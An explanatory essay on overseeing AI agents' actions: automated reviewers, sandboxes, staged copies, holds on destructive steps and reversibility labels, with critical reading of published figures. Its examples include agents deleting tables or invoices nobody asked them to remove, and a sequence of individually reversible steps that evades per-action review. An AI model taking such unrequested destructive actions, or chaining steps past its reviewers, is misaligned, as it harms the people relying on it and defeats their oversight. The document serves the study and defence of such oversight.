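OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs most commands in a sandbox, a restricted area that limits which files they can change and keeps them off the network. Its reviewer handles only requests to go outside. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give a typical breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

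- 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review.
- The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720.
- It denied seven. The agent found another way in four cases and asked the user in three.

Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times. The reviewer also caught 90.3% of invented cases of overreach, although these may be easier to recognize than real ones. It approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved, so it rarely blocks actions that users would allow, but this figure doesn't measure whether those users were right to approve.

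Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Gomes and McPeak compare the 7% figure with the roughly 40% of actions that were previously blocked for some corporate customers. Because one figure counts chats and the other counts actions, the comparison doesn't show how much interruptions fell. Gomes and McPeak also don't report how many harmful actions the reviewer misses.

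The need for review depends partly on what the agent can do. If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users to "fix the boundary first" instead of training the reviewer to approve them. The garden supplier could similarly give the agent a tool that emails only customers whose records the agent has just removed. That would prevent the mailing-list error even if nobody reviewed the emails.

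### Why 6.3% against 2.4% isn't a trial

Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automated reviewer in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and separately graded how clearly the user had asked for the action. Harm of 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer.

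These users chose their own mode instead of being randomly assigned one. This could make the reviewer look better if they kept manual approval for riskier work, or worse if they used the reviewer for longer tasks, in which more can go wrong.

The percentages also leave out every session that the safety systems didn't flag. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, and 24 of them cause serious harm. The harm rate is the same, but the percentages can still differ:

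| | Manual approval | Automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions, all flagged | 24 | 24 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 357 | 976 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

These counts are invented, but they show that the published gap could come entirely from how often the systems flag harmless sessions in each mode. The result is encouraging for the reviewer, particularly alongside the tester experiment, but it doesn't establish that switching modes would more than halve anyone's risk.

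### Working in a copy and approving the result

An agent can also do the work in an isolated copy and show a person what changed before anything becomes permanent. The manager might see this summary:

| Proposed change | Number |
|---|---|
| Customers removed | 2,000 |
| Invoices removed | 9,400 |
| Emails waiting to go out | 12,000 |

She never asked the agent to remove invoices, and the number of emails should match the number of customers. Both errors are easier to see in the summary than in the commands. The phone customers remain hidden, though, unless the summary also reports that 300 of the removed customers placed an order this year.

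*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps an agent's changes in a temporary version of the files and holds its messages in an outbox. The system checks the whole task before it makes the changes permanent and sends the messages, so it can detect harm that no single step reveals. In one example, an agent reads a log containing a password-like key, summarizes the log and posts the summary to a team chat. Each step is normal, but together they could expose the key.

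Chen and colleagues built 45 tasks that each led to harm. Their system stopped all 45 in time, while checks modeled on existing safeguards stopped 14. When people approved the risky actions, they answered one prompt per task. The researchers designed the tasks around the weakness their system addresses, so the perfect score is poor evidence of how the system would perform in ordinary work. The low number of prompts is more informative, because it shows that one decision can cover a whole task.

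A model can judge the result instead of a person. *Shall We Approve?* describes a system that runs each command in a container it can restore, records the effects, and gives a reviewer a short report. In one test, a user asked for a database migration, and the agent's command also deleted three tables. The report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The reviewer blocked the command, and the agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration.

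Its developers tested 102 tasks in which a tool that the user wanted to run also damaged a file. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command.

| Reviewer | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's reviewer | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| The new reviewer, in Claude Code | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| The new reviewer, outside Claude Code | 7.8% | 1.0% |
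| The same, without the report of effects | 17.6% | 61.8% |

The last row shows that without the report, a reviewer can't see what a command does and can prevent most of the harm only by also blocking a great many harmless commands. The developers ran Claude Code's reviewer on a model from another company, so 62.7% isn't the miss rate that Anthropic's customers would see. Making and restoring the container added about half a second to each allowed command.

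Isolation works only for effects that stay inside the test copy. Emails, for example, have to be held in an outbox, and the copy must not be connected to the real email service. A trial run may also differ from the real one if the command depends on the time or on live data.

The live data can change before the manager approves the summary. If she approves it the next morning, four of the 2,000 customers may have placed orders overnight. The software could refuse to continue if any record has changed, but then even a corrected postcode would stop it. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by distinguishing changes that make an approved action wrong from changes that don't matter. Just before deleting each record, the agent should check that the customer is still inactive.

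### Acting at once, or holding an action back

Asking for approval wastes time if the action can certainly be undone. Waghmare and Sufi let the agent act without asking only if the software first confirms that it has saved the old state. If saving fails, the agent has to ask. *Parallax* (2026) also proposes saving the affected data before any destructive step, but would require a person to approve irreversible actions that reach the outside world.

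The garden supplier's agent could save the 2,000 records, delete them and notify the manager. If a phone customer then calls to order and the clerk can't find her account, the company can restore her record. But if the agent saved only the customer table, the invoices are gone. The same oversight that left the invoices out of the agent's plan would lead it to wrongly call the deletion restorable. The agent should still ask for approval before sending the emails, because nobody can unsend them.

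Notifying only the agent is a poor substitute for notifying a person. *Shall We Approve?* also tested a system that showed the agent its own file changes after each command and left it to undo any damage. Of the 36 dangerous runs in which the agent never undid anything, 33 ended in harm.

The number of prompts this arrangement avoids depends on the work. It can be large for a coding agent, because much of the agent's work consists of edits that version control can reverse. But in the 1,209 ordinary runs that Waghmare and Sufi replayed, mostly of customer service, saving files first reduced the number of prompts only from 1,904 to 1,903. Few of the actions in those runs were edits to private files.

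The last arrangement delays a dangerous action for a set time. Railway holds deleted volumes for 48 hours, and Abdelwahab sums up the company's approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". The agent keeps working without an approval prompt, and the manager has two days to notice an error.

A provider's hold may not cover the action in question. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer who had deleted the tables inside a database asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS received. The reply was that Railway's safeguards cover the deletion of a volume, not deletions inside a database. The garden supplier's agent also deletes records inside a database, so the company would need to build its own hold.

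The designer must also decide what happens when nobody responds. Railway carries out the deletion if nobody objects within 48 hours. *Right to History* (2026) proposes that an agent's held action should instead count as refused if nobody answers in time, and that the agent should continue with other work in the meantime. Refusal is the better default for the garden supplier's emails, because a late message does little harm and 12,000 wrong ones can't be recalled. But it would turn every hold on an ordinary file deletion into another prompt that somebody has to answer.

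A hold can also put irreversible steps last, as in the travel booking. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) delays such steps until the rest of the task has settled. The supplier's emails would then go out only after the agent had finished the deletion, so no customer would hear that the company had closed an account that still existed.

For this task, the company could do better by changing the email to say that the account will close in 30 days unless the customer replies. The phone customers could then point out the error themselves, which they couldn't do if the email were silently held. The manager should still check the recipient list before the email goes out.

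### Should people see only the irreversible actions?

The main disagreement is over where to spend a person's limited attention. One view is that she should see only irreversible actions, because the software can repair the others. *Magentic-UI* (2025), which describes a system for supervising web agents, comes close to this. Its developers label each type of action in advance:

- Uploading a file is always irreversible, so a person must approve it.
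- Scrolling a page never is, so the agent goes ahead.
- Clicking a button may be, so a model decides whether to ask.

Asking for approval only for irreversible actions saves a lot of time. If eight actions in 1,000 are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, reading a detailed prompt for each of them takes about four and a half minutes at 33 seconds per prompt. Reading one for all 1,000 actions would take more than nine hours. The evidence doesn't show that people read prompts better just because they see fewer, but a designer who needs only eight prompts can make each one much more informative.

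Cursor's and OpenAI's reviewers sort actions by the likely damage and what the user asked for, as well as by whether anyone can reverse them. This makes sense, because a reversible error can still be expensive. If the supplier restores its phone customers' records after a week, it still won't recover the orders it lost.

The most obvious objection to asking for approval only before irreversible actions is that actions may be mislabeled. An irreversible action labeled reversible runs without a prompt. Sufi's review changed about half of the sampled ratings, and Mohammadi and colleagues limit their result to correctly classified actions.

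Wrong labels make this approach less effective, but it can still stop more harmful actions than routine prompts do. If the labels identify 75% of irreversible actions, and the manager stops 76% of the harmful ones she sees, as volunteers did with the most informative prompts, she stops 57% of all harmful irreversible actions. Testers who were routinely asked about commands stopped only 13.6%. The 76% is probably too high for real work, but even if she stopped only 30% of the harmful actions she saw, this approach would do better than routine prompts as long as the labels identified at least 46% of irreversible actions.

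A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that several reversible steps can add up to irreversible harm. Suppose the agent moves the inactive customers to an archive, which it can undo. To save money, it then shortens the archive's storage period from a year to a day, which it can also undo. That night a routine cleanup deletes everything older than a day. The manager never receives a prompt, because each of the agent's actions was reversible when the agent took it.

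She would be more likely to catch this if she reviewed the whole task, provided that the review covered the scheduled cleanup as well as the agent's own commands. A hold on the cleanup would also help, because it would protect the data whatever steps the agent had taken beforehand. This is a strong reason to put the safeguard on the final deletion of data instead of relying on a label for each command.

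The third objection is about accountability. If an automated reviewer allows the deletion, the manager may have to answer for something she never saw. Manual approval at least records who made the decision, but it can also make her responsible for invoices that the prompt didn't list. If the company wants her to be accountable, it has to show her what her approval will do.

Some users decide which actions to check themselves by considering who would suffer from an error. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers who let the reviewer handle most of their work. One at Nuro, a self-driving company, still checks the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let the reviewer approve emails or chat messages. An engineer at Gusto, a payroll company, checks each command himself when he works on production systems,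 and says, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." Anthropic still advises users to check high-stakes production changes themselves.

Responsibility for repair may fall on somebody else. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assigns it to whoever controls the environment in which the agent acts, which may be the company using the agent, the platform provider or both. It expects them to stop the agent and also reverse its effects when necessary. The garden supplier controls its own database, so it would have to restore the invoices, and it should check before the agent starts whether it can do so.
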